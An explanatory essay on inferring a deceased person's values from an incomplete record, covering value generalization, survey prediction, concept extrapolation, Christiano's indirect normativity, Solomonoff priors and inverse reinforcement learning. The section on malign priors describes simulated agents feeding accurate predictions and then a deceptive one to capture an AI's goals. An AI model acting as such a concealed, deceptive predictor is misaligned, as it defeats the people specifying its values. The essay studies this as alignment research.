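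*Public statements* tend to omit the speaker's doubts and any opinions that would lose them friends. They also often omit how much the speaker would give up for what they value. Ana's two votes for stricter farming rules show which side she was on, but she gave up almost nothing by voting, so they don't show how much of her family's comfort she would have given up for the animals.

Ana may have been unusually frank. But in all these examples, information is missing partly because of its content, so the executor shouldn't assume that the gaps are random. Combining sources helps when they omit different things. For instance, a letter may explain why Ana made a payment, and the payment may show that she meant what she wrote. Combining sources helps much less with something she was ashamed of, because she would have kept it out of all of them.

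Gwern's *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay on how much information it takes to specify a person, gives a more optimistic view of gaps. It argues that any important influence a person has forgotten should still show in its effects. For example, childhood abuse might leave someone unable to form romantic relationships. The lack of relationships is then what matters, and it will be obvious from the record, so the record doesn't need to mention the abuse.

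That may be enough to predict how someone will behave. It is less useful for working out what they would endorse on reflection, because an absence of relationships also fits a person who likes living alone. After a long and honest look at their lives, one of these people might want things to be different and the other might not.

### Situations that Ana never met

Suppose the executor finds a notebook naming the recipient of every gift. The range from 42% to 72% then shrinks to a single figure. But none of the 100 gifts was a choice about everything Ana owned. For choices of that kind, the missing fraction is 100%, so Manski's range runs from 0% to 100%.

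de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this difficulty the *value generalization problem*. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to show it by running away from one. People care about far more outcomes than they ever get to reveal an attitude towards. A model could therefore agree with a person about every outcome in the record and still be wrong about the rest.

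His solution is to infer some values from others. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin almost certainly values things like health, and scorpions can harm people. The cousin values health *intrinsically*, or at least more basically, and values a scorpion-free bedroom *instrumentally*, as a means to health.

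The formula adds the two kinds of value:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to the person, and r(o) is its intrinsic value. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to the value the person can expect from x:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) × P(x if o) + V(not x) × P(not x if o)] − [V(x) × P(x if not o) + V(not x) × P(not x if not o)]

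The probabilities are the person's own beliefs, accurate or not. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets a flu shot because she doesn't want the flu. To use invented numbers, suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her, not having it 0, and the injection itself −2. She thinks her risk of flu is 4% with the shot and 10% without it.

1. With the shot, she expects −100 × 0.04 = −4 from the flu.
2. Without it, she expects −100 × 0.10 = −10.
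3. The impact of the shot is −4 − (−10) = +6.
4. Adding the injection's own −2 gives a total of +4, so she wants the shot.

If she believes instead that the shot *raises* her risk to 12%, its impact is −12 − (−10) = −2, and the total is −4.

| What Miriam believes | Flu risk with the shot | Flu risk without it | Impact | Injection itself | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shot protects her | 4% | 10% | +6 | −2 | +4 |
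| The shot causes flu | 12% | 10% | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| She is already immune | 0% | 0% | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Miriam dislikes the flu equally in every row, and whether she wants the shot depends only on her belief. De Font-Reaulx adds that the probabilities should describe what the shot *causes*. Frail people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch the flu, but that doesn't mean the shot made them ill.

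He criticizes much of the research on teaching values to machines for recording only how much a person values each outcome, not why. A program that watched Miriam get vaccinated might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It wouldn't learn that she wants to avoid the flu, so it would expect her to want the shot even if she were immune. An executor could make the same mistake by concluding only that Ana valued a particular charity. If she valued it because it helped animals, and it then closed, her reasons would also apply to another charity that did the same work.

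De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when a want depends on a false belief, as when someone smokes because they think it harmless. Defining values by reflection resolves this if the reflection procedure includes accurate information. If Miriam refused the shot because she believed the 12% figure, the executor of *her* estate could replace it with 4%, leave her values unchanged and get +4, so her recorded refusal would change to acceptance on reflection.

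This works only if the executor knows that a false belief caused the refusal. Even with accurate beliefs, Miriam would refuse if she hated needles enough to put the injection at −8, since 6 − 8 = −2. She would also refuse if the flu bothered her so little that she put it at −20, since the shot's impact would then be only 1.2, and 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. Correcting her beliefs would not change her choice in either case. A letter in which she wrote that the shot gives people flu would help settle why she refused, but even a complete record of a person's choices can fit several explanations.

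### Values with nothing behind them

Ana never wrote about meat grown from cells in a factory. If she cared about the suffering of farm animals and would have expected this meat to replace farms, the formula predicts that she would have welcomed it. The formula improves on a list of what she liked because the executor can apply it to an invention that appeared after her death.

Now suppose the charity announces that it will spend her money on farmed shrimp. In her letters she mentions only hens and pigs. If suffering mattered to her wherever it occurred, and shrimp can suffer, then this work would have mattered to her too. If she cared only about animals that she could look in the eye, it might not have. We can't tell which from the formula, because the intrinsic value of sparing shrimp is an input that somebody has to supply. The formula can be used to work out instrumental values in new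 situations, but only from intrinsic values that we already have.

De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage from David Hume that explains why. If a man is asked why he exercises, he will say he wants to stay healthy. If he is asked why he wants that, he will say sickness is painful. But if he is then asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. De Font-Reaulx's method can follow this chain in either direction, but it can't predict an attitude that isn't connected to the chain.

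The formula also needs Ana's intrinsic values on a common scale. Her monthly payments show how she weighed animals against small comforts. But the bequest might decide whether her family keeps its home, and she may not have used the same exchange rate when so much was at stake.

De Font-Reaulx's best examples avoid this difficulty. He argues that an AI could easily infer how people feel about an unprecedented catastrophe because it would damage nearly everything they care about. The same is true of scorpions on a smaller scale. When almost all of a person's known values support the same answer, rough estimates of their strength are enough. Ana's known values conflict, so the executor needs their relative strengths, which are treated as given in the formula.

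### What similar people would choose

Another way to fill the gap is to ask what people like Ana chose when they faced the situation. De Font-Reaulx accepts that this works for music, where Spotify predicts whether someone will like a band they have never heard. He expects it to fail when an answer depends on a person's particular circumstances, or when nobody has faced the situation before.

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested how well language models can predict a person's survey answers from their other answers. They took 253 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and rewrote the answers of about 93,000 people as plain statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 people, they gave a model up to 200 of the person's statements and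 asked it to choose the person's answers to 39 other questions. They repeated this with three different sets of 39. A coarse version of the test merged the answers into broad categories such as "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", while a fine version kept more of the original options.

| Method | Correct, coarse | Correct, fine |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
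| GPT-4o, told only age, sex, income and other demographic facts | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, given 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| The most common answer in the survey | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| The answer of the single most similar person | 69.8% | 53.5% |
| The majority answer among the most similar people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| A small language model trained on the survey | 74.7% | 60.6% |

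Even with 200 statements from each person, GPT-4o did worse than a method that ignored the person and always gave the most common answer. It had to interpret the statements without seeing how other people's answers were related. Methods that had other people's answers did much better. The small model, trained on at most 1,600 people per question, averaged 67.7% over the two versions, slightly above the 66.6% for a search through the whole pool of about 92,000 people. When the search was also limited to 1,600 people, its average fell to 62.4%.

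GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so its scores don't show what a language model can do now. The success of the similar-people methods doesn't depend on which chatbot is current, because they rely on patterns in people's values. The executor could infer a good deal about the opinions Ana never expressed from a few hundred that she did.

Even the best method got about a quarter of the coarse answers wrong and about two-fifths of the fine ones. The majority method is wrong exactly when someone differs from most of the people who resemble them. If Ana was an ordinary animal lover except in how seriously she took promises, the method would misjudge how seriously she took them, and the bequest may depend on that. Filling a gap this way assumes that the link between recorded and unrecorded opinions is the same for Ana as for everyone else, which is close to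 assuming that her missing opinions are missing at random.

Predicting survey answers is also easier than the executor's task. Thousands of other people had answered every question in the survey, so the test provides little evidence about situations without precedent. Jiang and colleagues warn that fixed, abstract questions lack the complexity of real life. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what a person told an interviewer, which may differ from what that person would say after reflection.

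### When a concept comes apart

Sometimes the gap comes from a word in the record whose definition fails in new circumstances. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "death" as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart always came with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to stop hearts and restart them. A police robot using the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

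The paper calls this breakdown *model splintering*. Features that always occurred together stop doing so, and a concept that relied on all of them no longer clearly applies. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

Ana's promise that her family would never have to worry about money could also be read in more than one way. Throughout her life, "my family" and "people close to me who are short of money" were the same people. Suppose her niece has since become rich. Ana may have meant only to prevent worry, in which case the money can go to the animals, or she may have meant to provide for her family regardless of need, in which case the niece should inherit. Ana never had to choose between these readings, and all her letters are consistent with both.

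Armstrong's experiments with images have the same structure. In the AXRP interview, he describes an AI that receives rewards for pictures of smiling people that all have the word "happy" written on them. The training pictures can't show whether the reward is for the smile or for the word. His team wants a system to notice when a new picture has one without the other, and to produce both interpretations as candidates. A picture has hundreds of features that could occur separately, and the new pictures show which of them do. In the same way, the executor learns from the niece's bank balance that "family" and "in need" don't always go together, and couldn't have learned this by rereading the letters.

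Armstrong regards producing a good candidate as harder than choosing among candidates, since most machine-learning systems produce only one. An executor would therefore do well to write down both readings of the promise before defending either. An extension can also go well beyond what the original speaker had in mind. Armstrong thinks "all men are created equal" extends fairly directly to votes for women, although the men who signed those words did not intend this.

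Armstrong suggests combining several candidates cautiously in order to act on them all, for instance by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one reading of Ana's promise scores each division of her estate by the niece's share, and the other by the animals' share. The logarithm of a share falls steeply as the share approaches zero, so the division with the highest combined score never leaves either side with nothing. If the two readings have equal weight, that division is an even split. If the executor gives the niece's reading twice the weight, she gets two-thirds. Armstrong calls this method a placeholder, and the executor would still have to choose the weights. He defends it by saying that people's values usually have diminishing returns. Few people could say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but almost any answer would leave a world with both art and people.

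The method fails when the candidates are exact opposites. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, imagined someone who wants a high bank balance today. They might want it high forever, or only until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and low from then on. Both extrapolations fit everything the person has done. Likewise, every letter Ana wrote fits the theory that she cared about animals until the day she died and wanted them to suffer from the next day on.

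Armstrong's first answer was that a real reversal would leave some trace in what a person says or does, and that we can ignore the theory if there is no such trace. He added that strange extrapolations tend to cancel out, since for each one in which a value reverses there is another in which it doubles. Filan objected that averaging a value with its exact opposite gives zero, so Ana would seem to care about nothing. Armstrong then compared the problem to the problem of induction, the question of why anyone may expect the future to resemble the past. He argued that theories with sudden reversals are more complex, though he didn't want to rely on this too much. He also pointed out that people's other values don't suddenly reverse, and that most people would say no if asked whether they wanted theirs to. The executor can safely reject the theory that Ana's concern reversed, but only on grounds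 like these, because the theory fits every page she left.

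## Specifying a person by the simplest model that fits the record

Armstrong was wary of relying on simplicity to rule out sudden reversals, such as Ana's concern for animals turning into its opposite when she died. In a 2012 construction, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano relies heavily on simplicity to decide which of the many models that fit a person's record counts as that person.

### Christiano's construction

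Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, wanted to specify a goal for an AI precisely. *Indirect normativity* is Nick Bostrom's name for telling an AI how to find the right goal instead of telling it the goal. In outline, the construction has four steps:

1. Put a person in a closed setting and record everything that reaches them (the inputs) and everything they do in response (the outputs).
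2. Find the simplest program that gives the recorded outputs when it receives the recorded inputs.
3. Place that program in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and let it think.
4. Adopt whatever values it eventually decides on.

The first two steps produce the reconstruction, the third is the reflection procedure, and the fourth obtains the verdict. Christiano calls this way of extrapolating "explicit" because it uses what the person would actually do in favorable conditions, rather than a theory of how thinking improves values.

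Nobody has to run the program. The hope is that an AI could reason its way to an approximate verdict instead. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay critical of the idea, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly, but which a mathematician can still estimate.

Christiano claims only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He doesn't think it solves the problem of controlling AI.

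Ana's executor has a much worse record than the first step would produce, because her papers are nearly all outputs. The executor can read what Ana wrote to her sister but not always what her sister had just written to her, and doesn't know what Ana had read or heard on the day she cancelled her payment. The executor also can't choose a subject who reasons well, as Christiano could.

### Simplicity in bits

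The usual measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because one line of code can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print them.

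The *Solomonoff prior* turns this measure into probabilities. A prior is the probability that someone gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, and here the hypotheses are all the programs that an idealized computer could run. Each program gets a weight that depends only on its length:

weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

Each extra bit in a program halves its weight. The probability of a string of symbols is the total weight of all the programs that print it. We can predict what follows 0101 by comparing the programs that print 01010 with those that print 01011. If the first group had a total weight of 0.03 and the second 0.01 (invented numbers), the next symbol would be 0 with a probability of 75%.

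This lets the executor safely ignore the theory that Ana's concern reversed. A program for that theory needs everything the ordinary program needs, plus an instruction to reverse and the day to do it. Picking out one day in ninety years takes about 15 bits, so the reversal program has at most about 1/33,000 of the ordinary program's weight, unless it has a shorter way to refer to the day she died.

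### Ten bits that decide a bequest

Suppose two programs, F and C, both reproduce every letter, payment and vote in Ana's record. They differ in a rule for what to do when a long argument about suffering conflicts with a promise. Ana never faced such an argument, so the rule never affected her papers. When we run each program through the calm month with the two essays, F ends with "family" and C with "charity". F happens to be 10 bits shorter.

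| | Program F | Program C |
|---|---|---|
| Length in bits | n | n + 10 |
| Probability it gives to the actual record | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the weight, if only these two fit | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Verdict after reflection | Family | Charity |

The odds of F against C, given the record, are the ratio of their weights multiplied by the ratio of how well they predict the record:

(2^(−n) / 2^(−(n+10))) × (1 / 1) = 2^10 = 1,024

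The record supplies only the second factor, which is 1, so the 99.9% comes entirely from the prior. Ten bits is slightly more than a computer uses to store one letter, and nobody would consider that a good reason to leave a woman's savings to one heir rather than another.

Christiano has pointed out that observation rules out wrong models quickly, because a small mistake in a simulated mind soon makes it predict badly. This applies only to mistakes that affect recorded behavior, and F and C make none of those. One answer from Ana at the end of a long reflection would have eliminated one of them, but no such answer exists, and more shopping receipts wouldn't help.

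Scientists also have to choose between theories that fit all their data. *What kind of place is this?*, an essay on why some theories seem more reasonable than others, gives the example of planetary orbits in Kepler's time, when ellipses and systems of circles upon circles fit the observations equally well. Astronomers preferred ellipses and kept observing. Perfect ellipses no longer fit the data, but a system with enough circles still does. Ana's executor can't keep observing, so they could never test a preference for the simpler program in this way.

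The 10-bit advantage may disappear in a different programming language, because a program's length depends on the language. A language with a short command for "keep promises" would favor F, while one with a short command for "reduce suffering" might favor C. For any two general-purpose languages, the difference in length has an upper limit that holds for every program, but the limit can be large. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, reports that one small program takes from 6 to 96 bytes depending on the language, a spread of 720 bits compared with the 10 that decided the bequest.

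Defenders of the prior answer that different languages lead to the same predictions as data accumulate. That offers some reassurance to a forecaster with an endless stream of observations, but Ana's record ended when she died. The prior also can't be computed exactly, and its computable approximations don't always converge, so it is hard to rely on both standard defenses, that the languages come to agree and that the prior can be approximated.

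We must also choose whether to use only the simplest program or count every program by its weight. Suppose 2,000 slightly different programs, each 10 bits longer than F, all end with "charity". Each has 1/1,024 of F's weight, so together they have nearly twice F's weight. Using only the simplest program gives "family", while counting them all by weight gives "charity" a probability of 66%. Ana's papers provide no evidence about which method is right.

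None of this makes simplicity useless. Without some such preference, the executor couldn't even reject the reversal theory. But it works when a rival needs a lot of extra machinery, and the programs that matter most for Ana's bequest may differ by very little. (Simplicity runs into separate trouble when someone uses it to split behavior into wants and biases, which the next section takes up.)

### When the shortest program describes something else

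F and C have both been models of Ana, but the shortest program that fits her record might not be. Christiano (2011) raised this problem in *Hazards for formal specifications*, four months before he published the construction. According to an AI-generated abstract of that post, he saw that if the universe follows fixed laws and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behavior may consist mostly of that description. Such a program would reproduce Ana's letters by simulating the whole universe and copying out what appears on her desk, so finding it would teach us nothing about Ana in particular.

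The prior depends only on a program's length, not on how long it takes to run, so it can give more weight to a program that simulates a whole universe than to one that simulates a single person. Xu compares several programs for predicting what a person will type next. One simulates the person and the room, another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning. The starting state of the universe may be much simpler to describe than the present state of the room. The third program also needs instructions for finding the right keyboard in all of space and time, which Xu expects to be complicated, but it could still be shorter overall.

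Such a program also makes the third step of the construction hard to carry out. It contains Ana only as one arrangement of matter among countless others, and someone would have to separate her from the rest of the world before putting her in a quiet room with two essays.

The abstract lists other hazards. A far more powerful agent might be simulating the person and could then control what the person observes and does. A sufficiently sophisticated subject might also realize that others are trying to model it and shape its answers accordingly. If the program that best fits Ana's record involves an agent like this, step 4 would adopt a verdict the agent had influenced.

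### The dispute over malign priors

Christiano later developed the worry about simulators into an argument that the Solomonoff prior is *malign*, meaning that beings with aims of their own control part of its predictions. Xu's essay is the best-known account. He introduces it with a joke programming language in which every character of code has to appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost anything in this language is to spell out, tenfold, the one command that runs ordinary Python, and then write the program in ordinary Python. In the same way, the shortest route to Ana's letters might go through another, simpler universe. The argument runs as follows:

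1. Some very short programs describe whole universes. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules. Xu estimates that about 16 bytes might be enough for its rules, a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life, and a place from which to read the output. He gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for universes of this kind.
2. Beings with aims may evolve in some of these universes and come to control much of them.
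3. They could work out that people elsewhere use the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions, and that events at certain places in their own universe count as predictions.
4. They could then simulate those people, produce correct predictions for as long as necessary, and produce a false one when it suits them.

A program for such a universe would match Ana's record perfectly up to the moment of decision, so checking it against her letters wouldn't expose it.

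Xu considers what would happen if a desperate humanity used the prior to construct a utility function (a rule that scores possible futures) and let it control the whole future. Few decisions could matter more, so simulated beings would have strong reason to target this one, and less reason to target a decision about Ana's savings. He concludes that the resulting function would probably represent the aims of beings in some simulated universe, perhaps with some weight on human values if those beings had struck a bargain.

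Xu also tries to estimate how large an advantage these beings might have. They only need to predict well in universes whose version of the prior favors them. He guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion qualifies, and that about one decision in a thousand is important enough. Concentrating on these cases would multiply their weight by a billion to a trillion, or about 30 to 40 bits. These figures are very uncertain, but an advantage of ten bits was enough in the example above.

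He discusses several objections, with a reply to each:

| Objection | Xu's reply |
|---|---|
| A program that predicts well and then turns malign must be longer than one that simply predicts well | The change of behavior isn't written into the program. The beings decide on it themselves, at no cost in length |
| Beings with opposite aims would cancel one another out | Weight falls so steeply with length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision |
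| Simulating other universes would use computing power that the beings want for other things | Some universes may have plenty, and the same simulations could bring influence in many places |
| The beings can't control the places from which simple programs take their output | Ordinary models of a person also need complicated instructions for where to look |

One proposed remedy is a *speed prior*, which also penalizes programs for running a long time. This penalizes programs that simulate universes, since they must run for a long time before anyone evolves. Xu cites Evan Hubinger's argument that even a very fast program could be malign, because it can run slower programs inside itself.

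Other critics doubt that the beings could know enough to carry out the plan. Because the Solomonoff prior isn't computable, nobody inside a computable universe can calculate it or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. The beings could study only the approximations that people might use, and a practical approximation would favor fast programs, which excludes most simulated universes. So the beings could influence only the ideal prior, whose use they can't predict. Defenders answer that influence doesn't require an exact simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signs of competence officials look for without simulating the government.

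In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes being skeptical of the argument at first. If the evidence really did suggest that we live in a simulation, Wyeth had thought, we should take that seriously too, and the prior would not be wrong. Conversations at a conference partly changed Wyeth's mind. Under the prior, observations are a stream of data that might come from anywhere, including the inside of a star, so a program needs extra bits to specify that they belong to a thinking creature. A universe whose inhabitants simulate only important decision-makers doesn't need most of those extra bits, which gives the simulators an advantage. Wyeth compares this reasoning to "I think, therefore God exists." People wouldn't give the simulators this advantage, because they already know that whatever does their reasoning is part of the world.

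Wyeth still thinks the argument relies on demanding assumptions about the simulators. Their universe has to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early and have vast computing power to spare, and its inhabitants have to care about influencing universes other than their own. The hypothesis also loses probability each time an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

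Others think the Solomonoff prior is not the main issue. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that a more general argument can replace the part about the prior. A reviewer of Xu's essay similarly expects trouble for any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations of its own observations. Xu notes that Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to the preferences built into neural networks. If they are right, changing the formula for simplicity won't remove the danger.

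The argument rests on a series of informal estimates about universes nobody has observed, and no one has done the calculation that would settle it. An executor has more reason to worry about F and C, because that problem arises under any rule for choosing among models that fit the record, whether or not there are simulators. But if the simplest program did contain simulators, anyone who had defined Ana's values as its output would have to accept the simulators' wishes as hers.

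### Handing the philosophy to the model

Mitchell Porter, commenting on the construction in 2012, raised a more practical objection. Christiano had described his work as formalizing value extrapolation, but Porter thought it only formalized handing that task to simulated people, who would have to work out how to get from a person's present values to better ones. He drew a comparison with a related proposal for an AI aligned with a tiny worm. Researchers would surely begin by finding out how the worm makes decisions, he argued, and he saw no reason to treat humans differently. He wanted researchers to work out how people decide, improve that process by its own standards, and build the result into an AI.

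When Christiano announced the construction, he said that with catastrophe threatening, he thought it better to concentrate on avoiding it and to delegate as much of the philosophy as possible "to someone on a more relaxed schedule". He added that nobody would want to run an AI with the values he described, but that a precise definition at least lets people state their objections concretely. Another commenter, discussing a rival design in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, liked Christiano's for being "more agnostic about meta-ethics", since it commits its designer to fewer views about what makes values correct.

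Delegation appeals to an executor because if anyone is to decide how promises weigh against suffering, it should be Ana, and the construction leaves the question to a model of her. Porter's alternative doesn't avoid the difficulty, because appealing to "its own standards" raises the problem of how Ana should choose a way of reflecting, which Carlsmith couldn't solve. But the delegation is only as good as the model's resemblance to Ana while it does the philosophy, which is where F and C disagree.

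*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the designer's judgments also enter through omissions, because any usable model of a brain leaves something out and each omission is a decision about what matters to ethical thought. Its best example is hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so a good model might leave hunger out. But people's sympathy for those who suffer depends partly on their own ability to suffer, so removing hunger might also weaken the model's sympathy. The essay suggests a model that gets hungry but makes no decisions until it has eaten. If Ana's concern for caged hens came partly from her own experience of discomfort, a model that never felt discomfort might gradually lose that concern over centuries of simulated thought.

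The length of the simulation is another such choice. The essay objects that the method replaces the question of what is right and wrong, which people have studied for thousands of years, with "how long do we run the simulation?", about which nobody has useful intuitions. Christiano answers that the reflection should run until we can expect it to have settled. The essay accepts that a model might eventually reach stable views, but doubts that this would make the other choices irrelevant.

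### Real people instead of hypothetical ones

Christiano later replaced the 2012 definition with another, in a report on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows. He gave two reasons. First, an AI clever enough to gain power might still be unable to reason about the output of such an abstract program. Second, the old definition relied on hypothetical people in circumstances very unlike anyone's real life, who might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

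The new definition uses people who go on living in the real world while an AI protects them. Each can delegate to a later person in a possible future, who can delegate again. The AI has to predict what these people would say they want for their own future. Christiano hoped these predictions would be fairly easy, since any AI that plans ahead must predict people and the future anyway. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell that they were part of a definition. They would be answering ordinary questions about what their AI should do next.

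In a discussion of the report, a questioner objected that the chain might lead to people in very unlikely futures, whom the AI would have no practical reason to understand. Christiano replied that he wanted to delegate only to people very similar to those who would actually exist, and that the AI would reason about them abstractly, without predicting their exact words. But he conceded that someone late in the chain might grow wiser and realize that an earlier step had been a mistake, yet keep quiet because saying so could cause the AI to choose a different future in which they would never exist. He thought it "not really clear how to handle that".

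Ana's executor cannot use the later definition. It replaces a model built from a fixed record with the continuing judgments of living people, and Ana can no longer be asked.

### Emulation learned from behavior and brain data

Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, suspects that emulating a person may be the only way to build a smarter agent that shares their values. An *emulation*, or upload, is a working copy of a person's mind on a computer. If nobody can scan the brain directly, a program would have to learn about it gradually, by observing what the person does and studying psychology and the physics of the brain. Meanwhile, it would act on its best guess about the person's interests. As it improved, it would come closer to being an emulation.

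The usual way to learn from behavior is *imitation learning*, in which a program practices predicting what a person will do in recorded situations. Wyeth takes seriously Yudkowsky's warning that an alien actress who can predict your every move must be cleverer than you are. Predicting Ana is generally harder than acting as she would, because it requires the probability of every letter she might have written rather than one plausible letter. Training might therefore produce a powerful predictor that plays Ana well on familiar material but behaves differently on anything new. This problem wouldn't arise with a fully predictable person, because producing the person's next action and predicting it would be the same task.

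Wyeth proposes to remedy this by giving the program more of the information that determines the person's actions, including recordings of brain activity. With data from the instant before an action, the program could just detect a decision the person had already made. The trainer would therefore supply recordings from earlier and earlier before the action, so that the program had to learn how the decision came about. Wyeth would also train the program from scratch rather than from a large existing model, to keep it from being much cleverer than the person it imitates.

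This is the most promising way so far to use the record to choose between programs like F and C. They behave identically on everything Ana did, but if they compute her choices differently, brain recordings might show which is closer to how she decided. The executor would then have evidence for one of them, whereas the Solomonoff prior distinguishes them only by length. The evidence would be indirect, since a recording of Ana considering a monthly payment might not show what would happen in her brain after weeks of argument.

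The plan is still a sketch. Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle is ensuring that the recorded inputs contain all the information about the outside world that the program needs, so that it has to model only the person. This resembles the 2011 hazard of a program that describes a universe. Commenters also doubted that a program trained in one set of situations would behave correctly in very different ones, a well-known weakness of machine learning. Wyeth replied that networks are rapidly getting better at this and that theorists are coming to understand why.

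Another commenter pointed out that people's values change over ten years, so a copy that thought much faster would soon drift from its original. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse such changes. The commenter suspected that this was mostly because they already had the new values by then. Wyeth agreed that a copy made only once would tend to drift and would have to keep studying its original to go on understanding that person's goals. Ana's copy couldn't do so. Answering a different commenter, Wyeth doubted that even one person's values always settle into one stable state, and guessed that the outcome depends on their environment. If that is right, the environment could change the verdict of even a perfect emulation of Ana, as the order of the two essays did.

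## Separating what a person wants from the mistakes they make

A perfect emulation of Ana would repeat her mistakes, but it would not show which of her actions were mistakes. The executor needs to know which ones were, because reflection should correct her mistakes and keep her wants. Ana's bank statements show a payment to a butcher almost every week, yet in several letters she wrote that she should not eat meat. Two familiar explanations fit both facts.

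| | Weakness of will | Lip service |
|---|---|---|
| What Ana wanted | To spare animals | Good meals, and the approval of friends who cared about animals |
| Her payments to the butcher | Lapses | What she wanted |
| Her letters | What she wanted | Politeness |
| Likely verdict on her savings | Charity | Family |

The same papers count in favor of the charity if Ana was weak-willed and against it if she was only being polite.

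### Working backwards from actions to wants

The standard method for inferring wants from actions is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which is a rule that gives each situation or action a number, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In chess, the rule might give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The inverse method starts with someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists independently developed much the same method. In outline, it has three steps:

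1. List the situations the person faces, the actions open to them and what each action leads to.
2. Assume some way in which the person turns wants into actions. Most versions assume that people choose the best action available, apart from random error.
3. Find the reward function that makes the recorded actions most likely.

Inferring what people want from their choices can work very well. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh things like traffic, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Knowing what people want also helps predict choices they have never faced. Economists have estimated what Danish car buyers want and used those estimates to predict the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried.

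The trouble is in step 2. A common version assumes that a person choosing between two options picks the first with odds of

odds = e^(α × how much more the first is worth to them)

where α measures how reliably they choose the better option. At α = 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never slip. Suppose Ana bought meat in 48 weeks of one year and beans in the other 4. The odds are 12 to 1, so if α is 1, meat was worth about 2.5 points more to her than beans. No positive value of α would let the executor conclude that she preferred beans. The formula does allow for mistakes, but it counts the four weeks of beans as the mistakes.

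*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program might predict this person's behavior well and still fail to identify what they value.

### Any wants fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without assuming that people are rational. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. Together these produce a *policy* π, a full account of what the person does in every situation:

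p(R) = π

Watching someone can reveal at most their policy π. The observer then has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R, which is like finding two numbers when told only that their product is 12. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

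| What Ana wanted | How she turned wants into actions | What she did |
|---|---|---|
| To spare animals | Gave in to appetite at the butcher's | Bought meat and wrote that she should not |
| Good meals and her friends' approval | Chose effectively | Bought meat and wrote that she should not |
| To be a concert pianist | Did what Ana did, regardless of her wants | Bought meat and wrote that she should not |

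The last row is absurd, but nothing in Ana's behavior contradicts it. The same trick produces three further accounts, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *degenerate*. Here they are for a single visit to the shops:

| Account of Ana | Reward for meat | Reward for beans | How she chooses | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Meat |
| Anti-rational, with reversed wants | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Meat |
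| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Buys meat regardless | Meat |

A helper who believed the first account would bring Ana meat. One who believed she was anti-rational would keep meat away from her, and one who believed she wanted nothing would have no reason to do either. Sensible accounts can also be reversed without changing the behavior they predict. If we reverse every want in the weakness-of-will account and also make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given, the two changes cancel out.

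To measure how much harm this ignorance could do, Armstrong and Mindermann use *regret*:

regret = value of the best possible policy − value of the policy actually followed

Both values come from the person's true reward function. Suppose Ana cared about only one of the two bequests and valued each outcome by the share of her savings that went to it.

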